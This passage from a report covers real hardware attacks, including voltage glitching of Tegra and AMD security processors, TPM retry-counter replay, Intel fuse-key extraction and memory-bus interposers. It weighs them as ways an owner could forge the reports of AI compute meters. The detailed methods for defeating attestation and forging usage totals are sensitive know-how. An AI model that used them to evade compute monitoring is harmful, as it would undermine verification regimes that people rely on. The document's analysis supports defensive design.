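The revised boot ROM also had defences against glitching. Bittner and colleagues came across leaked source code for it, which contained most of the countermeasures that specialists recommend. For example, a program can make an important check twice, so that skipping one instruction does not bypass it. It can also represent "yes" and "no" by values so different that a small error will not turn one into the other.

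Team Xecuter nevertheless sold a modchip that used voltage glitching on the corrected consoles. The owner or a repair shop soldered it inside the case, and it repeated the glitch at each start-up. The blogger jpeisach (2025) notes in *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* that hacking later Switch models requires a modchip and that Nvidia's protections make even this difficult.

Correcting the bug therefore left the attacker's other route open, but it made an attack more expensive. An owner could previously break any Switch with a cable, whereas each corrected console needed a purchased part and skilled work inside the case.

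Nintendo and US prosecutors pursued the sellers. In February 2022 a federal court in Seattle sentenced a leading member of Team Xecuter to 40 months in prison. He had already agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million in a separate civil case. Legal action can disrupt a business that advertises to the public, but it would do much less against a data-centre owner whose own engineers built the implants. A state that had left an agreement could ignore such legal action.

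### Glitching the Tegra X2

Nvidia introduced the Tegra X2 in 2016, and manufacturers used it in products where a security breach could be dangerous, including Tesla's Autopilot computer. The X2 did not have the Fusée Gelée flaw, so Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether its boot processor would resist glitching.

The researchers bought an ordinary Nvidia developer kit and connected it to a PC, a transistor that briefly short-circuited the chip's power supply, and a programmable logic board that timed these pulses. They removed some of the components that smooth the voltage. They describe the equipment as cheap and readily available.

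Working out where to aim the glitches took more effort than assembling the equipment. Nvidia lets device makers write one of the later boot stages, so the researchers could run test programs on the boot processor and confirm that glitches disturbed it. A file describing the chip's protection settings was missing from Nvidia's main software package, but Nvidia had published it in another. The leaked source code for the Tegra X1 and X1+ also greatly improved their understanding of the X2.

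The researchers found a second factory route in the part of the boot ROM that anyone could read. When Nvidia needs to analyse a faulty chip, the ROM can accept a program over a serial cable and run it with full privileges. It checks the program for transmission errors but does not require a signature. Nvidia uses fuses to disable this loader in finished chips, and the researchers used a glitch to corrupt the ROM's check of those fuses.

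Bittner and colleagues' automated search produced its first two successes after roughly eight hours. Once they knew when to glitch, they could open the loader within ten seconds, and usually within two. They explain that a glitch that works 1% of the time can be more useful than one that works 10% of the time if the attacker can try it much more often.

The glitch let them read the complete boot ROM and the keys that decrypt other secrets in the chip. They used these to decrypt Nvidia's next boot stage. The ROM probably also holds up to 63 keys, one for each device maker, that protect the makers' secrets while a factory burns them into the fuses. Nobody can change these keys after production, so a key leaked from one chip would also put that maker's other products at risk.

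All of this happened in a laboratory, on a developer kit. Bittner and colleagues argue that an attacker could build the same method into a permanent implant, and cite Team Xecuter's modchip as evidence that this is practical. Each attempt takes a few seconds, so the implant would barely delay start-up.

Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that glitching affected the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or metal shielding, and building smoothing components into the board. The researchers pointed out that an attacker could move the chip to a custom board without these obstacles.

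Nvidia has patented a glitch detector for new chips, in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. Bittner and colleagues consider the approach promising but warn that a given detector may miss some glitches. An attacker can also induce faults with electromagnetic pulses, without touching the power supply. Bittner and colleagues recommend combining detectors with careful software, but do not expect the combination to stop every attempt.

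Nvidia was right in its 2018 notice that the X2 did not have Fusée Gelée, but a researcher named Katze later found a different serious flaw in the chip's USB recovery mode. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Katze glitched the X2 in a Magic Leap One headset to copy out the boot ROM, then found the flaw by studying the code. As with the X1, glitching exposed secret code containing a flaw that was easier to exploit than the glitch itself. Nvidia cannot correct the X2 flaw by software update, and Katze believes that it can be used to bypass secure boot on any X2 device with an accessible USB connection.

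### The Switch 2

Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in June 2025 with a new custom Nvidia chip, and sold 17.37 million consoles by the end of the year, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026). The chip, called the T239, has much in common with Nvidia's Orin chips. Switchbrew's *Switch 2*, a page on a wiki about Nintendo's consoles, lists two notable protections. Pointer authentication adds a cryptographic check to memory addresses, making it harder to redirect a program. The chip also appears to encrypt some regions of memory.

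One day after the Nintendo Switch 2 launched, the developer David Buchanan showed that he could run a small piece of his own code on it, but only with an ordinary application's permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reported that he saw no practical use for the exploit. In July 2026, *Switch 2* (Noorali, 2026) described another exploit, which worked offline but did not give full access or run pirated games.

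The first public jailbreak of the Switch 2 followed in October 2026, sixteen months after the console's launch. Hajhamid's *jailbreaking the switch 2* (2026) describes using software alone to run code inside the console's system services, which made it possible to modify games and copy saved files. The work took about two weeks with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hajhamid connected Codex to an old and a new Switch so that it could press buttons and see the screen, and added a small motorised lever to restart the new console after a crash. The owner has to repeat the jailbreak after every restart, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026).

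The unpatchable 2018 flaw also helped Hajhamid break into the Switch 2. Because hackers control the original Switch's root of trust, Hajhamid could decrypt and read the software written for it. That software included SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool that also runs on the Switch 2, and Codex found a flaw in it that provided a way in. Hajhamid could not read the Switch 2's system services at first, but expected its file service to resemble the original console's and looked for a flaw there.

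SmileBASIC 4 disappeared from Nintendo's US and European online shops within days. On 10 November 2026, less than three weeks after the jailbreak became public, Nintendo released firmware 23.5.0, which closed the operating-system flaw (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). The jailbreak had not reached the boot ROM, so Nintendo could repair consoles it had already sold. Owners who declined the update could keep using the jailbreak.

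## AMD's Platform Security Processor, 2018 to 2026: signature checks, glitches and replayed storage

AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), introduced in 2013 and now called the AMD Secure Processor, is a small Arm core with its own memory, on the same chip as the main processor cores. It is a closer match for a compute meter than the Switch's defences, which only had to keep unapproved software off a console, because the PSP also signs statements that people elsewhere rely on.

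The PSP runs first when the computer starts. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues explain in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) that its boot ROM checks the firmware as Intel's does, with a public key whose hash is stored in the ROM. The main cores start later.

On AMD's Epyc server chips, the PSP also manages the keys for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD launched in 2016. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, on one server under a control program called a hypervisor. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that only the PSP can access, so the hypervisor cannot read that memory. The PSP signs an attestation that lets the customer check that SEV is on. On PCs, the PSP, like Intel's Management Engine, can also run the Trusted Platform Module as a program called a firmware TPM.

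### Thirteen flaws and one day's notice, 2018

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's Ryzen and Epyc processors and in a chipset sold with them. It had given AMD less than 24 hours' notice, whereas researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to prepare a fix. CTS Labs did keep the technical details out of its public report. Its chief technology officer argued that waiting so long to disclose flaws leaves customers unaware that they are at risk.

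Critics suspected a financial motive. CTS Labs' disclaimer said it might have an economic interest in the shares of the companies it wrote about. Within hours, Viceroy Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), published a report calling AMD's shares worthless. But the flaws were real. Trail of Bits, a security company that CTS Labs had paid to check them, confirmed that the attacks worked, and AMD acknowledged the problems about a week later.

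One group of flaws, Masterkey, let an attacker defeat secure boot by writing altered firmware to the flash chip without the PSP's checks detecting it. Two other groups, Ryzenfall and Fallout, were mistakes in how the PSP handled requests from the main cores. An attacker could use them to reach protected memory or run code on the PSP.

AMD promised firmware updates and replied that every attack required administrator access, which already gives an attacker many other ways to do harm. Like Intel's similar reply about the Management Engine, this does not help a verifier who distrusts the owner, because the owner is the administrator. It also fitted poorly with AMD's earlier claim, quoted by Buhren and colleagues, that SEV would protect a customer's data even from "an administrator with malicious intentions" at a cloud data centre.

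### Old firmware and a key that AMD could not revoke, 2019

Buhren, Werling and Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin tested that promise on the first generation of Epyc chips in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019). They found mistakes in how the PSP authenticated its firmware, which let them load their own firmware. AMD had already fixed the mistakes in a newer release, but the chips still accepted older releases, so a dishonest cloud provider could roll the firmware back to a vulnerable one.

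An attacker with code on the PSP could override a customer's setting that forbids debugging a virtual machine, then use the debugging commands to decrypt its memory. The attacker could also extract the chip's attestation key, AMD's "chip endorsement key", and use it to claim SEV protection for a machine that had none.

The stolen attestation key did more lasting damage than the faulty firmware because it stayed valid after a firmware update. On these chips the key did not depend on the firmware version, and Buhren and colleagues point out that AMD had no way to revoke it.

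Only the first generation had this firmware flaw. For the third generation, AMD introduced SEV-SNP, a new version of SEV that ties the attestation key to the firmware's security version, as Intel's Tiger Lake does. This was the right fix for the 2019 attack, and it worked until researchers attacked the boot ROM.

### One glitch for three generations, 2021

By 2021 nobody had published a comparable firmware flaw for the second and third generations of Epyc, which use AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 designs. Buhren and colleagues looked for an attack that needed no firmware flaw, and chose to glitch the voltage while the boot ROM checks AMD's public key. If the ROM accepts the attacker's key instead, every later check uses that key too, and the attacker can sign any firmware.

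A modern processor constantly sends commands to a regulator on the motherboard to raise or lower its supply voltage, and the regulator does not check where they come from. Buhren and colleagues soldered two wires to this connection so that a small controller could send its own commands and briefly lower the voltage. They did not need to know the boot ROM's internal workings. After each failed attempt, the controller restarted the chip and tried again about three seconds later, making more than 1,100 attempts an hour.

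The controller cost about $30 and the device for rewriting the flash chip about $12, not counting the server. The paper reports that preparation took just under four hours for a server with a Zen 3 chip, including the search for the right glitch. The automated search produced its first success in less than six hours on each of the three chips tested, one per generation.

Once the researchers had narrowed the settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts worked. That rate was enough because the equipment ran unattended. A success took an average of 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. Successes came at uneven intervals, so these averages do not give a worst case. The three chips tested covered every processor design that supported SEV at the time.

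Buhren and colleagues describe two ways for a dishonest employee of a cloud company to use the attack. In the first, the employee leaves the controller, which is small enough to fit, inside the server and starts the machine with altered PSP firmware that ignores the customer's ban on debugging. On a Zen 2 system, this firmware let the researchers decrypt the memory of protected virtual machines. The customer's attestation check would still succeed, because the report measures the virtual machine and not the PSP firmware that produces the report.

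The second approach is to extract the attestation key from one chip and use it elsewhere. The attacker can buy a processor of the same generation as the target's and glitch it on a workbench, without touching the target server. With the extracted key, the attacker can forge a report that makes a protected virtual machine trust a malicious helper program during a move between servers, and the helper then receives the keys to the virtual machine's memory. The attacker still needs access to the cloud company's management software, but has to do the physical work only once.

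### How the version scheme gave way

SEV-SNP's changing keys should have limited the damage. The scheme relies on a hash function, H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The chip derives a starting secret, s₂₅₅, from its fuses. For firmware with security version v, it applies H to that secret 255 − v times:

s_v = H(H(… H(s₂₅₅) …)), with 255 − v applications of H

The secret for version 10 takes 245 applications of H, and the secret for version 11 takes 244. Firmware with the secret for version 11 can apply H once more to get the secret for version 10, which AMD permits for compatibility. Firmware with only the secret for version 10 cannot get the one for version 11, because that would mean reversing H. The chip repeats this for each firmware component's version number and calculates the attestation key from the final result.

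The firmware's header contains its version number, and only AMD's signature on the header guarantees that the number is true. After a successful glitch, the boot ROM accepted a header signed by the researchers instead. They could give their code the highest possible version number, and the boot ROM then gave it secrets from the top of the chain. From these they calculated their Zen 3 chip's attestation keys for every possible combination of firmware versions, including versions AMD had not yet written. As proof, they signed their paper's title with extracted keys, producing signatures that anyone could check against public keys from AMD's server.

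A rule that accepts only reports from recent firmware is therefore useless against someone who has glitched the chip.

Buhren and colleagues propose calculating the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's code would then receive a key derived from its own hash, which no verifier would accept. Nvidia's H100 already derives its attestation key from measurements of its firmware. The drawbacks are that every update, even one unrelated to security, produces a new key, and the chip can no longer issue keys for older versions. The method also depends on the boot ROM computing the hash correctly, so designers would have to protect that step from glitches too.

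The attack needed physical access to each chip, and AMD could not correct the boot ROM of chips it had already sold. An owner of metered chips would find it more attractive to extract keys on a workbench than to install a controller in every server. Each key would sign false reports for only one chip, but the owner could process chips in batches before installing them, and an inspector at the data centre would find no controller or extra wiring.

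### The firmware TPM and Tesla's heated seats, 2023

A firmware TPM holds the keys that unlock a PC's encrypted disk, but it has no permanent storage of its own. It encrypts its data with keys unique to the device and stores the result in the motherboard's flash chip (Werling, Prein and colleagues, *Hello Again*, 2026).

In 2023 researchers at the same Berlin university used voltage glitching against this arrangement in an attack they called faulTPM. As AleksandarK describes in *AMD faulTPM Exploit Targets Zen 2 and Zen 3 Processors*, they extracted a secret unique to the chip and used it to calculate the keys that protect the TPM's stored data. A TPM normally refuses further guesses after too many wrong PINs, but an attacker who can decrypt its data can test PINs on another computer without that limit.

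According to TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability*, the glitching equipment cost about $200 and the attack required hours of physical access. On Zen 1 and Zen+ processors, an unpatchable flaw in the boot ROM made the glitch unnecessary, and an attacker needed only a device for rewriting the flash chip.

For a meter, the consequences would be worse than a leaked PIN. If a meter encrypted its log with keys derived from the same kind of secret, an owner who extracted the secret could decrypt the log, change the total to any number and re-encrypt the log. The meter's approved firmware would then accept the false total as genuine.

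At the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, three of the Berlin researchers and an independent colleague showed that the same kind of glitch worked on the entertainment computer in recent Teslas. That computer used an AMD processor with the PSP as its root of trust. Glitching the PSP gave the researchers full control of the computer and could unlock paid features without payment. Tesla owners had a reason to cheat in this way because Tesla sells some features as software purchases. The hardware for heated rear seats, for example, can already be in the car, and the car's computer switches it on after payment.

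Their changes survived restarts and Tesla's software updates, and Tesla could not patch the underlying weakness. They could also extract the key that identifies the car to Tesla's internal network. An owner making repairs could use that key to move the car's identity to a replacement computer without Tesla's help.

The Tesla attack is the closest precedent for an owner cheating a compute meter. In both cases the owner has the hardware and wants more use from it than the seller or regulator has allowed. Tesla knows what each customer has bought and could compare its records with what the car reports, but the owner controls the computer that prepares the report. The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not sell it as a service, and a heated seat is worth far less than a month of unrecorded work on an AI cluster.

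### Attacks that need only an administrator, 2026

Glitching has to be done chip by chip, but two flaws that became public on 11 August 2026 can be exploited without physical contact with the hardware. Four Intel researchers found them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, traces both flaws to reference code that the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, publishes for manufacturers to build on. The CERT/CC notice, *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), lists AMD and Intel as affected.

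The first flaw lets an attacker get a certificate authority to certify a false TPM key, then use that key to sign false attestations. The second lets an attacker measure small differences in how long the TPM takes to decrypt a message. The attacker may then be able to decrypt data meant only for the TPM and, under some conditions, also forge attestations. Both attacks require privileged access to the TPM's commands, which an owner has.

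AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* rates the flaws 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10. The affected products range from the Ryzen 3000 series to the current Ryzen 9000 and AI 400 series, and include Threadripper workstation chips and Epyc 4004 and 4005 chips for small servers. AMD began sending corrected firmware to computer makers in May 2026, three months before the announcement, and ordinary users who install the update should be safe. But if an authority has already certified a false key, updating the firmware does not cancel the certificate.

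For metering, these flaws would be more dangerous than the 2021 glitch, because an owner could exploit them in software across a whole cluster. Shared code also spreads a mistake beyond one manufacturer, so a verifier who bought chips from two suppliers as a precaution could find the same flaw in both.

AMD's larger server chips have also had flaws. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a debugging interface on Epyc processors that a privileged attacker could switch on. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) describes missing protection for some of the chip's internal settings, which might let an attacker with administrator rights run code on the PSP. AMD built the PSP to resist attackers with administrator access, but eight years after CTS Labs' findings, that access was still sometimes enough to threaten it.

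AMD responds differently to physical attacks. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published by AMD, reports that academic researchers found a possible way to run code on the PSP of Epyc chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series. AMD began supplying updates in November 2025, but it regards the attack as outside SEV-SNP's threat model because it needs physical access. It takes the same view of attacks on the memory bus. A meter built on the PSP would therefore have the same limit on its protection against physical attacks.

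### Winding back a retry counter, November 2026

The most recent attack on AMD's firmware TPM does not target its keys or code. Windows lets people unlock a PC with a PIN as short as four digits, and its disk encryption, BitLocker, can require a PIN of at least six digits at start-up. These PINs are safe only because the TPM counts wrong guesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, it locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes, so trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 19 years.

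The firmware TPM keeps its count of wrong guesses in encrypted data on the flash chip, so an attacker can copy the data, make some guesses, and write the old copy back. Werling and colleagues tried this simple replay on nine computers. Seven detected the old copy and refused to use it. The other two, AMD desktops with a Zen 2 and a Zen 5 processor, accepted it and returned to the earlier count.

Many newer PCs defend against replay with monotonic counters inside the flash chip. The security coprocessor and the flash chip share a secret key. Each time the stored data changes, the coprocessor increments the counter and includes the new value in the encrypted data. At the next start, the coprocessor reads the counter and receives a signed response that includes a random number from its request, so nobody can reuse an earlier response. It then compares the counter with the value in the stored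 data, and a mismatch means the data is old.

Werling and colleagues found two ways round this defence. They removed the flash chip from the motherboard and put their own small board, built around a $5 microcontroller, between it and the processor.

| Computer | What fails | What the attacker needs | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, with counters in the flash chip | The PSP never confirms that the counter went up | A board that blocks the command and answers "done" | AMD, with new firmware |
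| AMD or Intel, with counters in a Winbond flash chip | The flash chip leaks the key for its signatures during a voltage glitch | A glitch, then a board that signs false counter values | Winbond, with a new chip design |
| AMD desktops tested without such counters | Nothing detects an old copy | A device for rewriting the flash chip | AMD, by adding protection that these machines lack |

The flash chip signs its response when the processor reads the counter, but it does not sign its confirmation that the counter has increased. AMD's PSP accepted that unsigned confirmation without reading the new value. Intel's coprocessor does read the new value, so it would detect that an increment command had been blocked. The flaw affects AMD machines regardless of which company made the flash chip.

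Winbond's flaw is in the flash chip itself. With the researchers' best settings, a glitch revealed the key in about a second. The key is supposed to change each session, but Intel's coprocessor supplied the same input at every start, so one glitch gave a key that kept working. Winbond has over a quarter of the market for this type of flash memory.

Werling and colleagues showed that they could block the failed-PIN counter on an HP laptop with an AMD processor. Windows forced a restart after five wrong PINs, and at each restart their board restored the old data. A script read the screen and typed the guesses. It started close to the correct four-digit PIN and found it after 236 tries in 57 minutes. At that speed, trying all 10,000 PINs would take 40 hours, compared with 69 days under the documented lockout.

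The reduction from 19 years to 20 days comes from a second test, on an Intel laptop with Winbond flash. BitLocker's start-up screen adds no limit on guesses beyond the TPM's, so the researchers got the full 32 guesses after each restart. They found the right PIN in just under seven minutes, after trying 236. The 20-day figure is a projection from that speed to all one million possible PINs. Because the replay works the same way on both laptops, Werling and colleagues expect either method to work against either kind of PIN.

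The researchers told AMD about the flaw in February 2026. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reported that AMD confirmed the flaw on 17 November and planned fixes for most affected chips by February 2027. The new firmware will also have to block rollback. Winbond is considering a change to its silicon but has not committed to one. There were no reports of attacks outside the laboratory.

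Microsoft responded by raising its recommended minimum for Windows PINs from four digits to six. Each additional digit makes the search ten times longer. The researchers estimated that going from six digits to eight would lengthen the BitLocker attack from 20 days to six years.

### The same problem in a meter

The count of wrong PIN guesses and a meter's total of work done both have to survive a loss of power, and on present designs both would sit in memory that the owner can copy. A thief guessing a PIN has to replay the old data thousands of times before one guess succeeds, and a longer PIN raises that number. A meter has no equivalent protection, because its owner gets the full benefit from a single replay.

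Suppose an AI chip reports its total usage every Monday. The owner copies the flash chip just after one report, runs the AI chip all week, and restores the copy during a restart on Sunday night. On Monday the meter signs a report that shows an almost idle week. Checking the firmware and attestation key would not expose the false report, because the firmware is the approved version and the key has never left the chip. The verifier's random challenge does not help either, because the meter includes the old total in a new report.

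Even if the verifier kept earlier reports, the owner could hide a week's use by restoring an old copy whose total was no lower than last Monday's. Rounding the total up by an hour at every restart, which is a defence against well-timed power cuts, would help little because it would add back only one hour of the hidden week. More frequent reports would help more. The old copy takes effect only when the chip restarts, so an owner who faced hourly reports would have to restart every hour, losing computing time and leaving a suspicious pattern of interruptions.

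The surest protection is to keep the counter inside the chip, where there are no exposed wires to intercept. All the Intel machines without counters in their flash chips still detected the simple replay, apparently with a timer-based counter in the Management Engine. Werling and colleagues recommend that Intel return to that design, but they tested it only against the simple replay, so we don't know whether it would withstand a stronger attack.

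Permanent rewritable memory is difficult to build into the most advanced chips, which is one reason manufacturers use a separate flash chip. A meter could partly make up for this by burning one fuse for each week's worth of computing. It would need about 160 fuses over a three-year service life, and a replay could then hide at most one week's worth in total. The meter would have to read each fuse back and stop the accelerator if it had not burned. Otherwise, an owner who could block the burning could repeat the attack on AMD's PSP, which did not check that its counter had increased.

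If a meter uses an external counter, the counter should stop at its maximum value. The flash chips that Werling and colleagues tested went back to zero after about 4.3 billion increases. The researchers forced this in roughly four weeks on a Winbond chip and six on chips from Macronix and GigaDevice. Macronix dismissed the problem because normal use would take some 680 years to reach the maximum, but an owner who had obtained the counter's key could deliberately run it round to an earlier value in four weeks.

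Tying the counter to one processor also makes the flash chip hard to replace. During the research, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the flash chip in a Framework laptop. The processor would not accept a replacement because it lacked the original's secret key, so the whole board became useless. In a large cluster, some flash chips will fail every year without any tampering. If the manufacturer offers a way to pair replacements, a dishonest owner can use it to restart the total from zero, so the verifier would need to approve each repair and carry the old total over to the new chip.

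## Keys taken out of the hardware, 2019 to 2025: Intel's root keys and forged Nvidia attestations

The researchers who ran their own code on Intel's Management Engine in 2017 could not read the secrets in the chip's fuses, from which the engine derives its other keys. Over the next eight years, researchers read the fuse secrets of some Intel chips. In 2025, another group extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers by recording their memory traffic, then used the keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected work on Nvidia GPUs.

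### Unique secrets under a shared key

Intel creates a random chipset key for every chip and encrypts it before sending it to the factory, which burns the encrypted value into the fuses. On older chips the factory does the same with a private attestation key. The Fuse Encryption Key, which encrypts these secrets, is the same throughout a chip generation.

The encryption protects against someone willing to destroy a chip to read its fuses. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key for Intel Security* explains that a blown fuse looks different from an intact one under an electron microscope, so a well-equipped laboratory can read the fuses. If Intel stored the values unencrypted, the laboratory could then impersonate the chip to any service that trusted it.

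Intel also restricts access to the fuses while the chip is running. A fuse controller releases the secrets only to the Management Engine, and only while the chip is locked against debugging. In debug mode, it supplies a substitute key that Intel's attestation system does not accept. Once the boot ROM has decrypted the real secrets and derived working keys from them, it blocks further requests until the next reset. The Fuse Encryption Key stays in a hardware key store, where software can use it but is not supposed to be able to read it.

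Many of the working keys depend on the firmware's security version number:

k_v = F(C, purpose, v)

Here C is the chipset key, v is the version number and F is a one-way function. If k₃ leaks, nobody can calculate k₄ from it. But the method works only while C stays secret, and Intel acknowledged in 2020 that it could not restore trust securely if an attacker had also compromised the boot ROM.

### A gap of a few hundred microseconds, 2019

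The Management Engine shares its chip with other small processors, including one that handles motion and light sensors. A memory-protection unit controls which of them can read or write the engine's memory. On many chips this unit stayed off for several hundred microseconds after the engine came out of reset, until the boot ROM turned it on. Intel disclosed the flaw in May 2019 as CVE-2019-0090.

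The engine's designers assumed that nothing hostile could reach its memory so early. But the engine also resets when it wakes from a low-power state, and by then the other processors may already be running. An attacker who controlled one of them could read the engine's memory during the gap, or take control of the engine by changing the data its boot ROM was using.

Positive Technologies tested this on a Cannon Lake machine whose maker had not completed the last manufacturing step, which let the researchers load their own firmware into the sensor processor. They copied out the engine's boot ROM but did not demonstrate extracting the fuse secrets, because the timing was too unreliable. Intel still accepted that an attacker might obtain the chipset key and the attestation keys.

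Intel issued firmware that blocked the known routes into the engine's memory on chips it had already sold. It switched the protection on by default in Ice Lake and later designs.

Intel's white paper lists Node Manager, which measures and limits a server's power use, among the functions that a successful attacker could undermine. Intel warned that after an attack, a server might ignore its administrator's limits, and nobody could trust its measurements. Node Manager is the closest thing to a compute meter among the engine's functions, and it depended on the same boot ROM as the others. Intel also warned that providers of protected video would stop trusting the machine, "with no recovery".

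### Unlocking a chip and locking it again, 2021

Positive Technologies then found a more reliable way to get the fuse secrets from Intel's Atom-based chips. The method used CVE-2021-0146, a flaw in the unit that tracks whether a chip is in debug mode.

Someone in debug mode can change hardware settings, including those that determine which parts of the chip can read protected data. Intel therefore designed the chip to leave debug mode only when it lost power completely, which would also undo the changes. The researchers found that a voltage glitch could reset only the debug unit, which returned the chip to its locked state with the altered settings still in place. The fuse controller then released the real secrets because it could not detect that the chip had been unlocked.

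The glitching attacks on Tegra and AMD chips needed extra wires or components. Here the researchers used the chip's own voltage regulator, with no external power source and no changes to the circuit board, so an inspector would find no soldering marks.

The researchers' first demonstration did not work on Gemini Lake, the successor to Apollo Lake, because Intel had restricted an internal tracing feature they relied on. The debug unit still had the same weakness, so they were able to find another way to read the secrets. According to Positive Technologies, Intel could remove the weakness only by redesigning the unit's power supply in a new generation of chips.

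The secrets that came out were still encrypted. At this stage Intel's two-layer design was doing what it should.

### One extraction for a whole generation, 2025

Mark Ermolov, who had helped find the 2017 flaw, broke the remaining layer. In August 2024 a Positive Technologies researcher announced the extraction of root keys for SGX, an Intel technology that isolates sensitive programs. Intel (2024) replied that the test machines lacked the latest fixes and had not been configured as it recommends. The full account of the Fuse Encryption Key followed on 20 March 2025, according to Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025).

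The hardware key store passes keys to the chip's encryption circuits. Software cannot read a key there, but it can overwrite part of one, because firmware sometimes loads its own keys in pieces. If a key is in the store's secure mode, trying to overwrite any part of it erases the whole key, but Intel had not put the Fuse Encryption Key in that mode.

An attacker who can overwrite a key one piece at a time can also guess it that way. The Fuse Encryption Key has 128 bits, so guessing it whole could take 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Guessing it one byte at a time takes at most 256 attempts for each of its 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total.

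Intel had explained its choice in 2020. The shared key also decrypts the private attestation key, which software must be able to read because the hardware cannot do the necessary elliptic-curve calculations. Intel thought that secure mode would prevent software from reading it. Positive Technologies replies that only the chip's hashing circuit withholds results in secure mode, while the encryption circuits return them. The researchers suspect, though they call this speculation, that Intel used another company's cryptographic design, added the less secure mode to get around a limitation of the hashing circuit, and then mistakenly applied that mode to the most important key.

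Ermolov extracted the key from one Apollo Lake chip and one Gemini Lake chip, and Positive Technologies published both keys. Anyone who obtains the encrypted fuse values from another chip of either family, for example by reading the fuses under a microscope, can now decrypt them without extracting the key again. An attacker still has to get the encrypted values out of each chip, so the published key alone does not let anyone impersonate every Apollo Lake machine.

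A firmware update cannot restore trust in a chip whose secrets have leaked. An attacker who knows C can calculate k_v for every version, including unreleased ones, and Intel cannot change C because it is stored in fuses. AMD's version scheme failed for the same reason after the 2021 glitching attack, and Intel's similar scheme, adopted with Alder Lake, would not help either.

The flaws do not affect all Intel chips equally.

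| Chips | Start-up gap (2019) | Debug-state flaw (2021) | Fuse Encryption Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake | Affected | Affected | Extracted and published |
| Skylake, Kaby Lake, Cannon Lake and Coffee Lake | Affected | Not affected | Same weakness, but not part of the published extraction |
| Ice Lake, Comet Lake, Tiger Lake and later | Not affected | Not affected | Same weakness, according to Positive Technologies, but no published way to reach it |

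Among Intel's server platforms, the 2019 gap likewise affected Purley, the first platform for Xeon Scalable processors, but not its successor, Whitley.

### A sound design and a wrong setting

Researchers at Positive Technologies praise Intel's architecture but say that mistakes in its implementation made the security model meaningless on the affected chips. They think that if every component worked as intended, it would be hard to find a flaw with irreparable consequences, even in theory.

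The distinction is fair to Intel's architects, but it doesn't help a verifier, who has to rely on the chip Intel built. The architecture is also partly to blame, because Intel chose to use one Fuse Encryption Key for a whole generation of chips. As a result, a wrong setting broke one of the two layers across that generation.

Intel said in a 2025 statement that it had already mitigated all the reported flaws, and that machines were not susceptible if they had current firmware and their makers had completed its recommended manufacturing steps, including turning on hardware protection against rollback. The researchers had physical access to a machine whose maker had skipped a step. According to a Positive Technologies press release carried by Zawya, Intel rejected the report and declined to do more. The affected chips are out of production but remain in cars, e-readers and small PCs, and Positive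 Technologies was mainly concerned that someone could plant spyware in them during assembly or repair.

Intel's answer shows that a compute meter would depend heavily on the company that assembles the machine. Intel recommends a free program that checks whether the manufacturer completed the final step, but the owner would run it, so a verifier would need to inspect the machines itself before delivery.

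Revoking a leaked key is also hard. Up to version 14 of the engine, Intel used an anonymous signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID. A verifier could confirm that a signature came from some chip in a large group, but not which one. According to Intel, it could revoke a single chip if it had the leaked key or a signature known to come from that key, but otherwise it would have to revoke the whole group. The anonymity protected people's privacy when they watched films, but anyone verifying a compute meter has to know which chip reported which total. Intel replaced the scheme in version 15 with certificates that each chip issues for its own firmware.

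Positive Technologies also objects to a debugging program that Intel can sign for its own use. The boot ROM normally erases the fuse secrets before it runs other code, but it leaves them accessible to this program. The researchers have never seen a copy, but they believe that Intel's engineers use it to investigate hardware faults and could use it to extract the secrets from any machine. Under a treaty, the other side might worry that the chipmaker, or a government that can pressure it, could use such a program to forge a meter's reports.

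### Reading the memory of an up-to-date server, October 2025

On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on current servers with every update installed, whereas Ermolov's extraction worked on old chips with known flaws.

The name refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor that keep programs and data secret from whoever operates the machine. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three store most of their data in ordinary plug-in memory modules, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there.

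*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment record the traffic. The researchers report building their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and an ordinary soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

They could not decrypt what they recorded, but they didn't need to. Intel's servers encrypt memory in a repeatable way:

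c = E_K(a, m)

The encrypted value depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted value appears on the wires. Suppose an address always holds either "yes" or "no". An observer who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise every later answer without knowing the key.

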